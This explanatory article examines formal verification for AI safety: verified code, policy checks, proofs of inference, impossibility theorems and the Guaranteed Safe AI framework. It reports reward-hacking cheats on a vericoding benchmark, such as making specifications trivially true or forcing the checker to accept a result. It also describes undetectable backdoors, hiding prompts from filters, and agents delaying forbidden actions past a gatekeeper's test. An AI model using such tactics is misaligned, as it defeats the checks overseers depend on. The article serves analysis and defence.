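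Their shield instead calculates a range for each probability and plans for the worst values in that range. In simulated tasks, including two versions of Pac-Man, shields built on simple estimates often missed the required level of safety when data were scarce. The new shields met it, though the system earned lower rewards until it had more data. With very little data, the researchers sometimes couldn't build a shield because no course of action was safe enough under the worst-case assumptions.

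This turns a deductive proof about a known environment into a statistical guarantee about an unknown one, here with 95 per cent confidence. The guarantee still needs outside knowledge, because no amount of data can rule out an outcome that has never occurred, so the researchers assume either that they know which outcomes are possible or that every possible outcome has at least a certain probability. They also collected their data by trying every action in every situation in a simulator. Nobody would try every action with real cars on ice, so in practice the guarantee may depend on how realistic the simulator is.

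### Verified code in place of the network

A program, unlike a steering command, can come with its own proof. In vericoding, a person writes a specification, and an AI system writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it. No method can decide for every possible program whether it meets its specification, but a proof checker doesn't need to, because it can reject any program without a valid proof.

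Tegmark proposes using vericoding to replace networks. Instead of deploying their most powerful networks, developers would use them to discover new algorithms and write these as verified code. He argues that if the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio worked out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write the code and would then verify it, rather than put him on board to steer.

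His success rates come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which he co-authored. The study tested nine language models on more than 2,000 specifications in each of three languages. Each model usually had five attempts per task and saw the checker's error messages after each failure.

| Language | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine | Large-number arithmetic, solved by at least one |
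|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% | 48.4% |
| Rust, with the verifier Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% | 4.8% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% | 12.9% |

The figures Tegmark quotes (82, 44 and 27 per cent) are in the middle column, which combines models, so a developer with only one model should expect less. Combining models is fair here because the checker can identify a valid proof whichever model wrote it. Tegmark's comparison for an easier task, proving existing Dafny code correct, is less fair. He says success rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year, but the first figure is for one model and the second is for several combined. The best single model in 2025 reached 89 per cent, which is still fast progress.

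Bursuc and colleagues say the tasks can typically be solved in under 100 lines of code. They had to block several ways of cheating, such as replacing the specification with one that is always true or inserting a command that makes the checker accept the result without proof. When they inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand, about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor translations from another language. So in roughly a quarter of the successes they checked, the model had proven something other than what the task's designers intended.

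Newer results vary widely. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly repairs its own proofs. It verified 725 of 782 existing Dafny programs (92.7 per cent), but these were already written and needed only hints for the verifier. The VeriContest benchmark, published in May 2026, has 946 programming-contest problems in Rust. According to *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from a description for 92.18 per cent of them, but when given correct code and a specification, it produced a valid proof for only 13.95 per cent.

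GPT-5.5 had one attempt per problem and no feedback, so the second figure understates what AI systems can do with more time. The very long proofs from OSS-Verify show how much an agent can achieve if it can keep trying. The results suggest that producing proofs increasingly depends on computing power, at least for small and medium-sized programs.

The source of the specifications is much less clear. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) presents a benchmark of 400 problems in which the model must write its own specification from a description. A model succeeds only if its program passes the verifier and its specification covers every item on a list of requirements written by the researchers. The list guards against weak specifications, but it also serves as a specification itself, and nobody has made such a list for programs outside a benchmark.

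For many of the tasks people use AI for, nobody knows how to write a formal definition of a correct output. A doctor who wants a program to recognise skin cancer in photographs can't specify which arrangements of pixels show cancer. The same is true of translating a novel or comforting a grieving customer. A model could produce a program for any of these tasks, and a checker could confirm that the program never crashes, but it couldn't prove the outputs correct without such a definition.

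Tegmark conjectures that the fraction of their knowledge that AI systems can write down will grow as they become more intelligent. He observes that cats can't code and that people can write down a modest fraction of what they know. The trend may continue, but people have long studied how they recognise faces and still can't write down the rules, so the skills that are hardest to write down may be the ones that made networks useful. Even a program that captured those skills perfectly would need a specification before anyone could prove it correct.

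Vericoding looks much more promising for software whose purpose people can state precisely, such as encryption, file formats and network protocols. Tegmark's group is working on Signal, which he says will be the first formally verified messaging app. A verified messaging app would be valuable even if nobody uses vericoding to replace a chatbot.

### Translating policies into logic

Amazon offers a tool called Automated Reasoning checks that lets a company check its chatbot's answers against its own written policies. The general method has three steps.

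1. A language model translates the policy into logical rules.
2. When the chatbot answers a customer, a language model translates the question and the answer into the same logical terms.
3. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, determines whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them, or does neither.

The third step is a real deductive proof. The other two are translations by a language model, and nobody has proven them correct.

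Suppose an airline's policy says "Customers may have a full refund if they cancel within 24 hours." A customer cancels after three days, and the chatbot tells her that she can have a refund. A language model could translate the policy as:

cancelled within 24 hours → refund

This covers only customers who cancel in time. It is consistent with giving her a refund and also with refusing one, so the solver can't reject the chatbot's answer. The airline meant:

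cancelled within 24 hours ↔ refund

Under this rule, only customers who cancel in time get a refund, so the solver rejects the answer. The two translations differ by one arrowhead, and the solver's result is correct for each.

Airline staff could catch this error, because the policy has to be translated only once and the rules may be short enough to read. The second step is harder to supervise because it happens for every answer. If a customer writes that she cancelled "the day after I booked", that could mean ten hours later or forty, and the language model has to choose. The check also can't establish whether she is telling the truth.

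*interwhen* (2026) describes a similar system, in which language models write a small checking program for each rule in a policy. One example is a shop's rule that refunds for cancelled orders may go only to the original payment source. The researchers want every rule to have a checker that agrees with it on every input. Proving this agreement would require an exact version of the rule to compare the checker with, but the original exists only in English. They also acknowledge that vaguer rules, such as "prioritize customer satisfaction", are even harder to check reliably.

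A vendor can measure how often the whole chain reaches the right verdict on a set of examples, but that figure is a test result. It would be misleading to call the chatbot's answers proven just because the last of the three steps is proven.

### Proofs that a particular model ran

The cryptographic records described earlier show that a particular model produced an answer, but not that the answer is true or safe. Researchers call them proofs of inference, where inference means running a trained model. The provider publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them, then runs the model and creates a proof that the output came from those weights. In *NanoZK* (2026), the provider creates a separate proof for each layer of the network and links the proofs with fingerprints of the values that pass from one layer to the next. The customer's software checks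 all the proofs and confirms that the fingerprint of the weights belongs to the announced model.

The technique could still help with safety indirectly. Customers usually can't tell whether the provider has changed a model since its last safety test. If an independent laboratory published the fingerprint of the model it tested, customers could confirm that their answers came from that model. They would then know which test results applied to it, though not whether those results were good enough.

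The main obstacle has been computing time. *DiFR* (2025) describes a system that takes about 44 minutes to produce a proof for a single token (a word or part of a word) from LLaMA-2-7B, a small model by current standards. It also repeats an estimate for another system, zkLLM, with a model about twice that size. For a 2,000-token answer, zkLLM would take about 23 days to produce the commitments and another 18 days to produce the proofs.

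*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on the smaller model and compared it with a much faster method. In the new method, the provider commits to all the intermediate values in the computation, then reveals only those along a path through the network for the customer to recheck.

| | zkLLM | The faster method |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's work | 388.3 seconds to create the proof | 5.8 milliseconds to commit, and a fraction of a millisecond for each value revealed |
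| Customer's work | 2.36 seconds | 12.44 milliseconds |
| Size of the proof | 183 kB | about 3.4 MB |

The faster method seems efficient enough for everyday use. But each check covers only the values the provider reveals, so it is a spot check rather than a proof about the whole computation.

### Rules around AI agents

AI agents, which use tools such as email and databases on a person's behalf, can do far more damage than a chatbot that only writes text. Security specialists recommend verifying some of the software around these agents. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research ranked areas of work by importance. Permission systems for AI agents came third, special hardware that isolates a model's weights and data while it runs came fourth, and formal verification of security properties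 came ninth. Formal verification here is meant to prevent specific dangerous actions, such as copying data out without permission, not to prove that an agent is safe in general.

Some of the paper's authors disclose a financial interest in these recommendations. One co-founded a start-up that sells software for overseeing agents, and several work for a company that tests the security of AI systems. Independent reviewers checked the paper with these interests in mind. The advice also makes sense on its merits, because isolation and access rules are among the few things around an AI agent that people can specify exactly. The seL4 microkernel, which keeps programs apart, is already verified, and its proofs would still hold under the same assumptions if one of those programs were an agent trying to escape.

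Access rules work in a similar way. A small program receives every request the agent makes, such as one to open a customer's record, and allows it only if a rule permits it. Engineers can prove that this program applies its rules correctly to every possible request. The proof is useful only if the agent cannot bypass the program.

Somebody also has to write the rules, and companies would like AI to do this too. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) presents a system that translates an agent's written instructions into Cedar, a language for access rules that Amazon released as open source. One component, the "hard critic", checks that the rules have valid syntax and don't contradict one another, and it always gives the same verdict on the same rules. A separate "soft critic" judges whether the rules match the original instructions. If the instructions allow the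 agent to open a customer's record only while it is handling that customer's complaint, a rule letting it open any record at any time would pass the hard critic, and only the soft critic or a person could catch the mistake.

Even when each rule is correct, an agent can cause harm by combining actions that the rules allow. For example, an agent that may open customers' records and send email could send one customer's address to a stranger without breaking any rule. A rule that lets it email only the customer whose record it has open would prevent this, but someone has to think of that rule in advance.

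## Do impossibility theorems rule out verified AI safety?

Companies that let AI agents write and run code would like a checker that decides whether each program is safe to run. A theorem from 1953 implies that no checker can do this correctly for every possible program. Some recent papers draw much larger conclusions. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) calls the very concept of a safety-critical AI system, as traditional engineering understands it, "a logical impossibility". This conclusion depends partly on the paper's definition of AI by its use in domains where enumeration is impossible. But verifiers have already proven properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, so the theorems must rule out something narrower.

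### Rice's theorem

Henry Rice proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. His theorem applies to properties such as never deleting the customer database, but not to properties of the program's text, such as being less than 100 lines long, which is easy to check.

The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program eventually stops or runs forever. Suppose a program H could always do this correctly. We could write a program G that runs H on G's own code, then runs forever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H would be wrong about G either way, so no such H exists.

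Suppose someone claims to have a perfect safety checker, and the forbidden action is deleting the database. For any program M, we can build a new program that does the following.

1. Run M in isolation, where it can't touch the database.
2. If M stops, delete the database.

This program is safe exactly when M never stops. A perfect safety checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The preprint *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) credits this construction to Alfonseca and colleagues.

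Much the same argument works for every other property of behaviour. Consider a program that runs forever and does nothing visible. If it lacks the property, choose a program Q that has it, and build a new program that runs M silently and then does what Q does. The new program has the property exactly when M stops. If the silent program has the property, choose a Q that lacks it, and the new program lacks the property exactly when M stops.

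Even a short, easily understood program can be hard to verify. Pérez-Acle describes one based on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The program goes through the even numbers and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not such a sum. Nobody can currently certify this program as safe. Testing it for a few million steps does not help, because mathematicians already know that there is no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸.

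### What a checker can confirm

For three rules, Pérez-Acle asks what a gatekeeper can still do if it must support every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Violations of a rule are confirmable if some procedure eventually finds such evidence against every program that breaks the rule and never against one that follows it. Compliance is confirmable if some procedure eventually finds evidence of compliance for every program that follows the rule and never for one that breaks it.

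| Rule | Violations confirmable? | Compliance confirmable? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

Each "no" means that no procedure works for every program, though many individual programs are easy to settle.

If a program deletes the database, the gatekeeper can confirm this by running the program until it does. But a program that has run for a million steps without deleting the database may still delete it on the next one.

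Confidentiality is harder because missing output can leak information. Suppose a payroll program must publish the same report whether the director's salary is high or low. If the salary is low, the program publishes a 0. If the salary is high, it runs M first and publishes the 0 only if M stops. If M never stops, the report stays empty, which reveals that the salary is high. But nobody can confirm this leak for every M, because an empty report may just be late.

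If a rule says that a program must eventually answer every request, a finite record can't prove that the program broke it, since a customer who is still waiting may get an answer tomorrow. The record can't prove compliance either, because it covers only finitely many requests. A ten-second deadline would make violations provable, since one late answer would show that the program broke the rule.

Pérez-Acle shows that evidence can confirm a requirement about visible behaviour only if a finite record can show that the requirement has been met and nothing the program does later can undo that. He advises rule-writers to use this form where they can, for example by requiring a program to publish a signed attestation before it acts. This advice is useful for audit trails but helps less with the harm itself, because most safety rules are about things that should never happen.

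He also shows how to find a safe program that a given checker fails to certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety from that checker and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A sound checker can't certify it, so the search never succeeds and the program is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the checker. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers, and the extra code came to about 940 characters each time.

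### Time limits

If every program must stop within an hour, the gatekeeper can run each one in a sandbox for an hour and see what it does. A time limit makes all three rules checkable, though the rule about requests also needs a limit on how many there are. One might hope that a clever checker could read the code and reach the verdict much faster.

A checker that correctly decides, for every program, whether it will perform a forbidden action within an hour must sometimes take about an hour to do so. This is because a program could run the checker on its own code, then perform the forbidden action if the verdict is "permitted" and do nothing if it is "forbidden". The verdict would be wrong whenever it arrived early enough for the program to act on it within the hour.

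Pérez-Acle tried this on eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. One ran each program for the full limit and was right every time. Each of the other seven was wrong at every limit about the program written against it. These seven included one that ran the program for half the limit and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction.

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a program could answer every question about their behaviour. But a machine with only 100 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and in the worst case an always-correct checker would need roughly that many steps. At a billion steps per second, that would take about 40 trillion years.

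### How often the hard cases come up

These arguments concern the worst program anyone could submit. To see how often the problem arises in ordinary programs, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million at random, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths between 4 and 24 instructions. Only 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, a test of the first 8 steps missed 30.2 per cent, a test of 16 steps missed 2.9 per cent, and a test of 32 steps missed 0.2 per cent. Across the whole collection, a test of 64 steps missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

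The confidentiality test wrongly rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent of compliant programs, depending on program length, no matter how long the test ran. In the longest tests, every wrongly rejected program published the same endless sequence for both secrets, but at different speeds. Whenever the test stopped, one output was longer than the other, so the test reported a leak.

The results suggest that the hard cases rarely arise by accident. However, Pérez-Acle excluded programs whose true status he could not establish, and these may include some of the hardest. Random instructions are also a poor model of what an AI agent writes. An agent could get past the gatekeeper by delaying the forbidden action until after the test.

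A gatekeeper can avoid the impossibility theorems by admitting only programs it can prove safe. It may reject some safe programs, but that doesn't matter as long as it admits the ones people need. The Linux eBPF verifier is meant to work this way, though bugs in it can let unsafe programs in. In proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof of its safety, and the gatekeeper only has to check that proof.

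The share of safe systems rejected depends on how crude the check is. Pérez-Acle measured this on tiny model systems, using a check that admits a system only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it. The check admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe systems with three states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. In one simple setting, better methods certified for safety 98.2 per cent of all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions, and made no mistakes. A programmer whose safe program gets rejected can often rewrite it in a form that is easier to prove.

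### Guardrails and incompressible prompts

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof by one of its scientists that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system from every adversarial prompt. The proof appears in Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026), published in the peer-reviewed journal *IEEE Security & Privacy*.

The proof uses a 1974 result by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin about Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. A million repetitions of "ab" have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random letters almost certainly have high complexity. Chaitin showed that, for every proof system, there is a number n such that the system can't prove that any particular string has complexity greater than n.

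Suppose a system could prove that no program shorter than a billion bits can print a particular string. Someone could then write a program that searches all possible proofs until it finds one of this kind and prints the string. The program needs about 30 bits to store the number one billion, plus a fixed amount of code that is far shorter than a billion bits. It would therefore print a string that, according to the proof, no program that short can print.

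In the 2025 preprint, Vassilev applies this argument to the statement that every algorithm that outputs a certain prompt is longer than n. This statement is about how far the prompt can be compressed, which a guardrail doesn't need to determine. The prompt in the proof also comes from the set that the policy already blocks. So the theorem does not establish that a harmful prompt gets through.

A program can perfectly enforce the rule "block every prompt that contains the word *bomb*", however long or complex the prompts are. The rule would still be a bad policy, because it blocks history students' questions and misses harmful requests in Spanish. This problem is the specification gap, which Chaitin's theorem does not address.

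Vassilev also states a version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. Such a system has finitely many possible prompts, so a table with the right verdict for each would be a perfect guardrail for any policy. For prompts of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the table would need 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ entries, which is too many to build, although logic does not rule it out.

NIST advises developers to keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails in response, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. This is still good practical advice, given the long record of successful attacks. Vassilev cites a large public competition in 2025 in which attacks on AI agents succeeded at a nearly perfect rate.

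In the preprint *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, which credits Vassilev's article as a key inspiration, Hasan (2026) makes a similar unsupported inference. The theorem is that, for large enough n, no fixed proof system can prove the combined statement "this case complies with the policy, and its complexity exceeds n". Hasan concludes that some compliant cases are impossible to certify. But the combined statement can be unprovable solely because of the claim about complexity. If the policy is "drive below 30 miles per hour" and a case consists of a speed of 25 and a huge file of random sensor noise, a checker only has to compare 25 with 30. It can't prove that the noise is incompressible, but it doesn't need to in order to certify compliance.

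Hasan sensibly recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each case. But a fixed proof checker would have to accept those proofs, so the recommendation works only if such checkers can certify complex cases after all.

### The limits of a trusted system

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. The theorem is sound, but its terms have unusual meanings. An "accurate" system never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". A system is "trusted" if people assume that it is accurate. It has "human-level reasoning" if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing, a peer-reviewed conference.

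In the simplest version of the proof, a program runs the AI system on the program's own code to check whether the program always stops. The program runs forever if the system answers "yes" and stops otherwise. An accurate system therefore can't answer "yes", so the program stops. Anyone who assumes the system is accurate can use this argument to prove that the program stops, but the system itself can't report this.

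The human has an advantage only because the system is assumed to be accurate. If it is inaccurate and answers "yes", the program runs forever and the human's proof does not hold. People may well have similar blind spots, since they can't be certain that their own reasoning is sound either. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge the long line of work on the limits of human reasoning and do not claim that people are superior in general.

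An earlier version of the paper used the word "safe" for what it now calls "accurate", and the new word is better. Answering "don't know" about a strange program does no harm. Under the theorem, an accurate system must sometimes abstain, and a bank could easily accept that from a program that checks its code. Panigrahy and Sharan note that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

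### Systems that modify themselves

A proof about one version of a system may not apply to the next. In the June 2026 preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can determine in general whether a certified safety property will survive a system's next change to itself. This follows from Rice's theorem, applied to the property "stays safe after the change". He accepts that a fixed system can be verified at one moment, but concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

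That conclusion is too strong if the designers restrict which changes the system can make. Suppose an installer accepts a new version only if it comes with a valid proof that the version is safe and can't alter or bypass the installer. If the first version meets these conditions, by induction so does every later one, however much the system's behaviour changes. OSS-Verify similarly requires a new proof when an agent patches a library.

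However, the installer will reject some safe improvements because nobody has found a proof of their safety. Gumbau Mezquita counts proof-carrying code as a sacrifice for reasons like this. The installer's proof checker also has to be trusted on grounds other than its own proofs. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent proof system capable of ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so a system can't use its own logic to establish that the logic is reliable.

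### Backdoors and filters

Results from cryptography are more worrying in practice, because they concern what anyone can do in a reasonable amount of time. In the peer-reviewed conference paper *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed how a dishonest supplier could hide a backdoor in a network, then slightly alter almost any input to get the answer they want.

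One of their methods relies on digital signatures, which websites use to prove their identity. The network behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature, and only the supplier has the key needed to make one. A customer could test the network for years without triggering the backdoor. For some kinds of network, the researchers also show that even someone who has all the weights and the training data can't efficiently distinguish a backdoored network from one without a backdoor. These results assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, as most modern cryptography does.

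Undetectable backdoors also limit verification. A sound verifier cannot certify a backdoored network as robust, because small changes to the input do alter its answers. If a fast verifier reliably certified the honest version, it could be used to tell the two apart, contradicting the result that no fast test can do so. No fast, sound verifier can therefore reliably certify even the honest versions of these networks. A bank that needs a guarantee could train its own network, or buy only networks designed to make certification easy, such as those with a known Lipschitz constant.

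*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, a 2025 paper by Ball, Gluch and colleagues, applies similar ideas to filters that screen prompts before they reach a language model. Such filters usually have much less computing power than the model, so an attacker can hide a harmful request inside a puzzle that the model can solve but the filter can't. The filter can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless request hidden in the same way. Blocking every prompt it can't decode would also block harmless ones. A filter with as much computing power as the model might do better, but it would be expensive to run.

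### Proving one program instead of all programs

A developer who wants to deploy a program has to prove something only about that program. The proof about sorting covers every list, and it is consistent with Rice's theorem, which means only that no single method can settle the same question for every program. If a program is hard to verify, the developer can choose another that does the same job.

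For a fixed ReLU network with bounded inputs, the question is decidable but NP-complete, and the worst cases may take far too long to solve. Verifying large language models is out of reach today, partly because of their size. Better methods could make size less of an obstacle, unlike the halting problem, which no method can solve.

Gumbau Mezquita objects to a proposal by Melo and colleagues (2025) to build AI only from designs guaranteed to stop. He cites a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot, which implies that no procedure can list exactly the statements true of all finite systems. But this theorem is also about all systems, while a company needs a true statement only about the system it deploys.

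Designers can also choose systems that they can prove things about, such as the shield for the hot-water tank. The cryptocurrency platform Ethereum charges for each step of a program and stops it when the money runs out, so no program on it can run forever.

The theorems do defeat several claims that a vendor might be tempted to make:

- "Our scanner correctly labels any program as safe or unsafe." Rice's theorem rules this out.
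- "Our scanner is always right about what a program will do in the next hour, and it always answers in seconds." A program that runs the scanner on itself and does the opposite would prove it wrong.
- "We can quickly inspect any network from any supplier and rule out hidden backdoors." If the usual assumptions of cryptography hold, nobody can do this.
- "Our lightweight filter blocks every harmful prompt and lets every harmless one through, whatever model it protects." An attacker could hide prompts in puzzles that the filter has no time to solve.

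A vendor could fix the claims about scanners by letting the scanner answer "unknown". Customers would then need to know how often it gives that answer on the programs they use, which testing can measure.

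## Can a proof cover what an AI system does in the physical world?

A proof about an AI system's effects in the physical world has to rely on a description of that world, which researchers call a world model. A proof that a drone never hurts anyone needs a description of wind, batteries and people, and a proof that a strand of DNA is harmless needs a description of cells. Developers can choose a program that is easy to verify but have no such choice about the weather or human biology. The shields for the water tank and the following distance each used a very simple world model. Some researchers want proofs that cover far more complicated surroundings, and a few think this is the only way to control very capable AI.

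### Proof against a smarter opponent

Tegmark and Omohundro are concerned with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at almost any intellectual task. Such an AI would probably find any weakness in the barriers around it, including those no human tester had thought of. But no amount of intelligence can make a false theorem true, so if engineers can prove that a barrier has no weakness, greater intelligence won't help the AI get past it. The engineers also don't need to be as intelligent as the AI, because they can use a small proof checker to check a proof that it finds.

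The main attraction of this argument is that it doesn't depend on the AI's goals. Tegmark and Omohundro think training models to share human preferences is valuable but not enough, partly because anyone can misuse a model whose weights are public. They would therefore build checks into machines. Under what they call a provable contract, secure hardware acts only after confirming that the action complies with a formal specification.

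They apply this to a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make the DNA, and spreads the virus with drones. The design software would release only designs that come with a proof of safety for humans, computer chips would run only certified programs, and the DNA synthesiser and the drones would run only if given a proof. The group would have to get past all of these checks.

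A proof rules out only the attacks that its model describes. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, mention that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. In one well-known attack, a program reads part of a memory chip so often that bits flip in a neighbouring part, which the program has no permission to change. Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending the proofs down to the hardware. But this requires a model of the chip, and a very clever opponent is most likely to notice what that model leaves out.

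### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* sets out a general framework for such proofs. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Bengio. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

- a world model, which predicts what would happen as a result of the AI's output,
- a safety specification, which states exactly which effects are acceptable,
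- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or gives a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

The proofs about neural networks described earlier relate a network's inputs to its outputs. With a world model, a proof can also cover the consequences of those outputs. For example, it can establish that the drone hits nobody, not only that it receives the command to climb. As with a shield, the verifier can check each output, so nobody has to understand the AI system itself.

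Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are some of their levels:

| Component | Lowest level | Some levels in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect; 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited; 4: models proven to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
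| Specification | 0: none | 2: rules in ordinary language, interpreted by an AI system; 3: hand-written formal rules for a few limited properties; 6: hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 2: a standard set of tests; 4: an automated search for failures; 9: a sound upper bound on the probability of failure | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

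Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, according to the paper. But a level 9 verifier combined with a level 1 world model would give a rigorous proof about a simulator nobody understands. Judging a claim that a system is "guaranteed safe" therefore requires knowing all three levels, since the weakest component limits the whole guarantee.

### Screening DNA

Laboratories routinely order synthetic DNA by sending a sequence of letters to a manufacturer. Dalrymple and colleagues describe, as one example, an AI system that screens these orders and approves a sequence only if it can verify that the risk of harm is below a conservative limit.

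The specification is to reject sequences that could help someone make pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and to accept those that benefit human health. A programmer could easily write a rule that rejects everything on a list of known viruses, but it would miss a new virus designed by an AI. A rule against anything that could harm a person would cover the new virus, but somebody would have to define harm and decide what to do about a sequence useful for both a vaccine and a weapon.

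The world model has to describe how molecular structure relates to disease. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. Biologists would have to establish those facts by experiment.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, says that Tegmark and Omohundro's version of this idea would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He points out that biologists have not identified about 40 per cent of the RNA in people, and that some recently discovered RNA assembles itself into shapes in the gut for unknown reasons. The verifier would also have to do quantum chemistry far beyond the current state of the art.

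*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by one of the framework's co-authors, argues that the verifier doesn't have to predict everything a virus does. It could guarantee that a virus can't infect people by modelling every pairing of a protein the virus codes for with a protein on the surface of human cells, and showing that none would let the virus into a cell. Each calculation would involve only a tiny patch of the cell's surface. This test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells too. The post therefore suggests allowing sequences that fail the test if a stock of antibodies could neutralise them. It admits that all this is too hard for current technology.

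The reply replaces a hopeless question with a narrower one that biologists might answer some day. But the model would have to be very accurate as well as cautious. Suppose a harmless sequence codes for ten proteins, and human cells have 3,000 different surface proteins. The verifier has to clear 30,000 pairs. If it wrongly flags one harmless pair in a thousand, it will raise about 30 false alarms for this sequence, so it will reject almost every order.

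The new specification also covers less than the old one. Showing that a virus can't enter a human cell in one particular way is useful, but it doesn't show that the virus is safe for humans. Some viruses use several proteins together to enter a cell, which a check of one pair at a time could miss, and a virus that destroys wheat could harm people without entering their cells.

A much more modest guarantee is possible with little knowledge of biology. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make specified pathogens. Engineers could prove that the machine compares every order with a list and refuses any match, although experts would still have to decide what goes on the list and how close a match has to be. Omohundro himself has said that he doesn't think determining which DNA sequences are safe is one of the easy early uses of proof.

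### Conservative models

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that any proof about the physical world will be about a "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain" representation of it. He also argues that such a proof would need detailed and complete data about the initial state of everything relevant.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that the model can be a sound overapproximation rather than an exact description. Such a model allows everything the real system might do, and possibly more. Suppose a hovering drone needs two seconds to climb out of reach, and the world model allows a person on foot to move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. If the drone climbs whenever someone comes within 6 metres, it will be out of reach in time. The proof covers everyone who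 walks or jogs, and doesn't depend on predicting where they will go.

A proof doesn't need exact initial data either. If the drone's sensors can be wrong by up to a metre, it can start climbing at 7 metres instead of 6. But somebody has to establish, probably by testing, that the sensors are never wrong by more than a metre.

More cautious assumptions also make the drone less useful. A cyclist at 8 metres per second covers 16 metres in two seconds, so the model is false for cyclists. If the engineers raise the model's assumed top speed for people to 10 metres per second, the drone has to stay 21 metres away from everyone and could hardly ever fly in a city.

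Dalrymple and colleagues show how to include the chance that the world model is wrong. If this chance is at most ε in each step, and the AI provably meets the specification for n steps according to the model, then the probability that it does so in reality is at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this is about 90 per cent for 100 steps, but only 37 per cent for 1,000. A 99 per cent guarantee for 1,000 steps needs an ε of about 0.00001. By the rule of three, engineers would have to compare the model with reality for about 300,000 steps without finding an error before they could claim an ε that low with 95 per cent confidence. The guarantee would then be statistical, even though part of the argument is a proof. It would also be least reliable against the clever opponents Tegmark and Omohundro worry about.

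Errors build up less over short periods, but Dickson also objects that guarantees may cover only short periods. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that short guarantees are enough if the system can keep renewing them. For example, an advanced AI controller could fly the drone while a simpler, verified controller stands by. Before each step, the verifier only has to confirm that the backup could still bring the drone to safety from wherever it will be two steps later. If the verifier can't confirm this, the backup takes over.

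This is a good answer for a drone, which can usually land, but it doesn't help with DNA, because nobody can recall a virus once it has spread.

### Has the difficulty only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one approach among several, but says of the framework, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Its defenders still have to convince him that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, or asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

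Moving a problem can be progress if the move makes the problem easier to inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. Similarly, a reviewer could read the description of the hot-water tank in a few minutes but would learn little from the weights of the network that controls the valve. The advantage is much less clear for human biology, because nobody has a short description of it.

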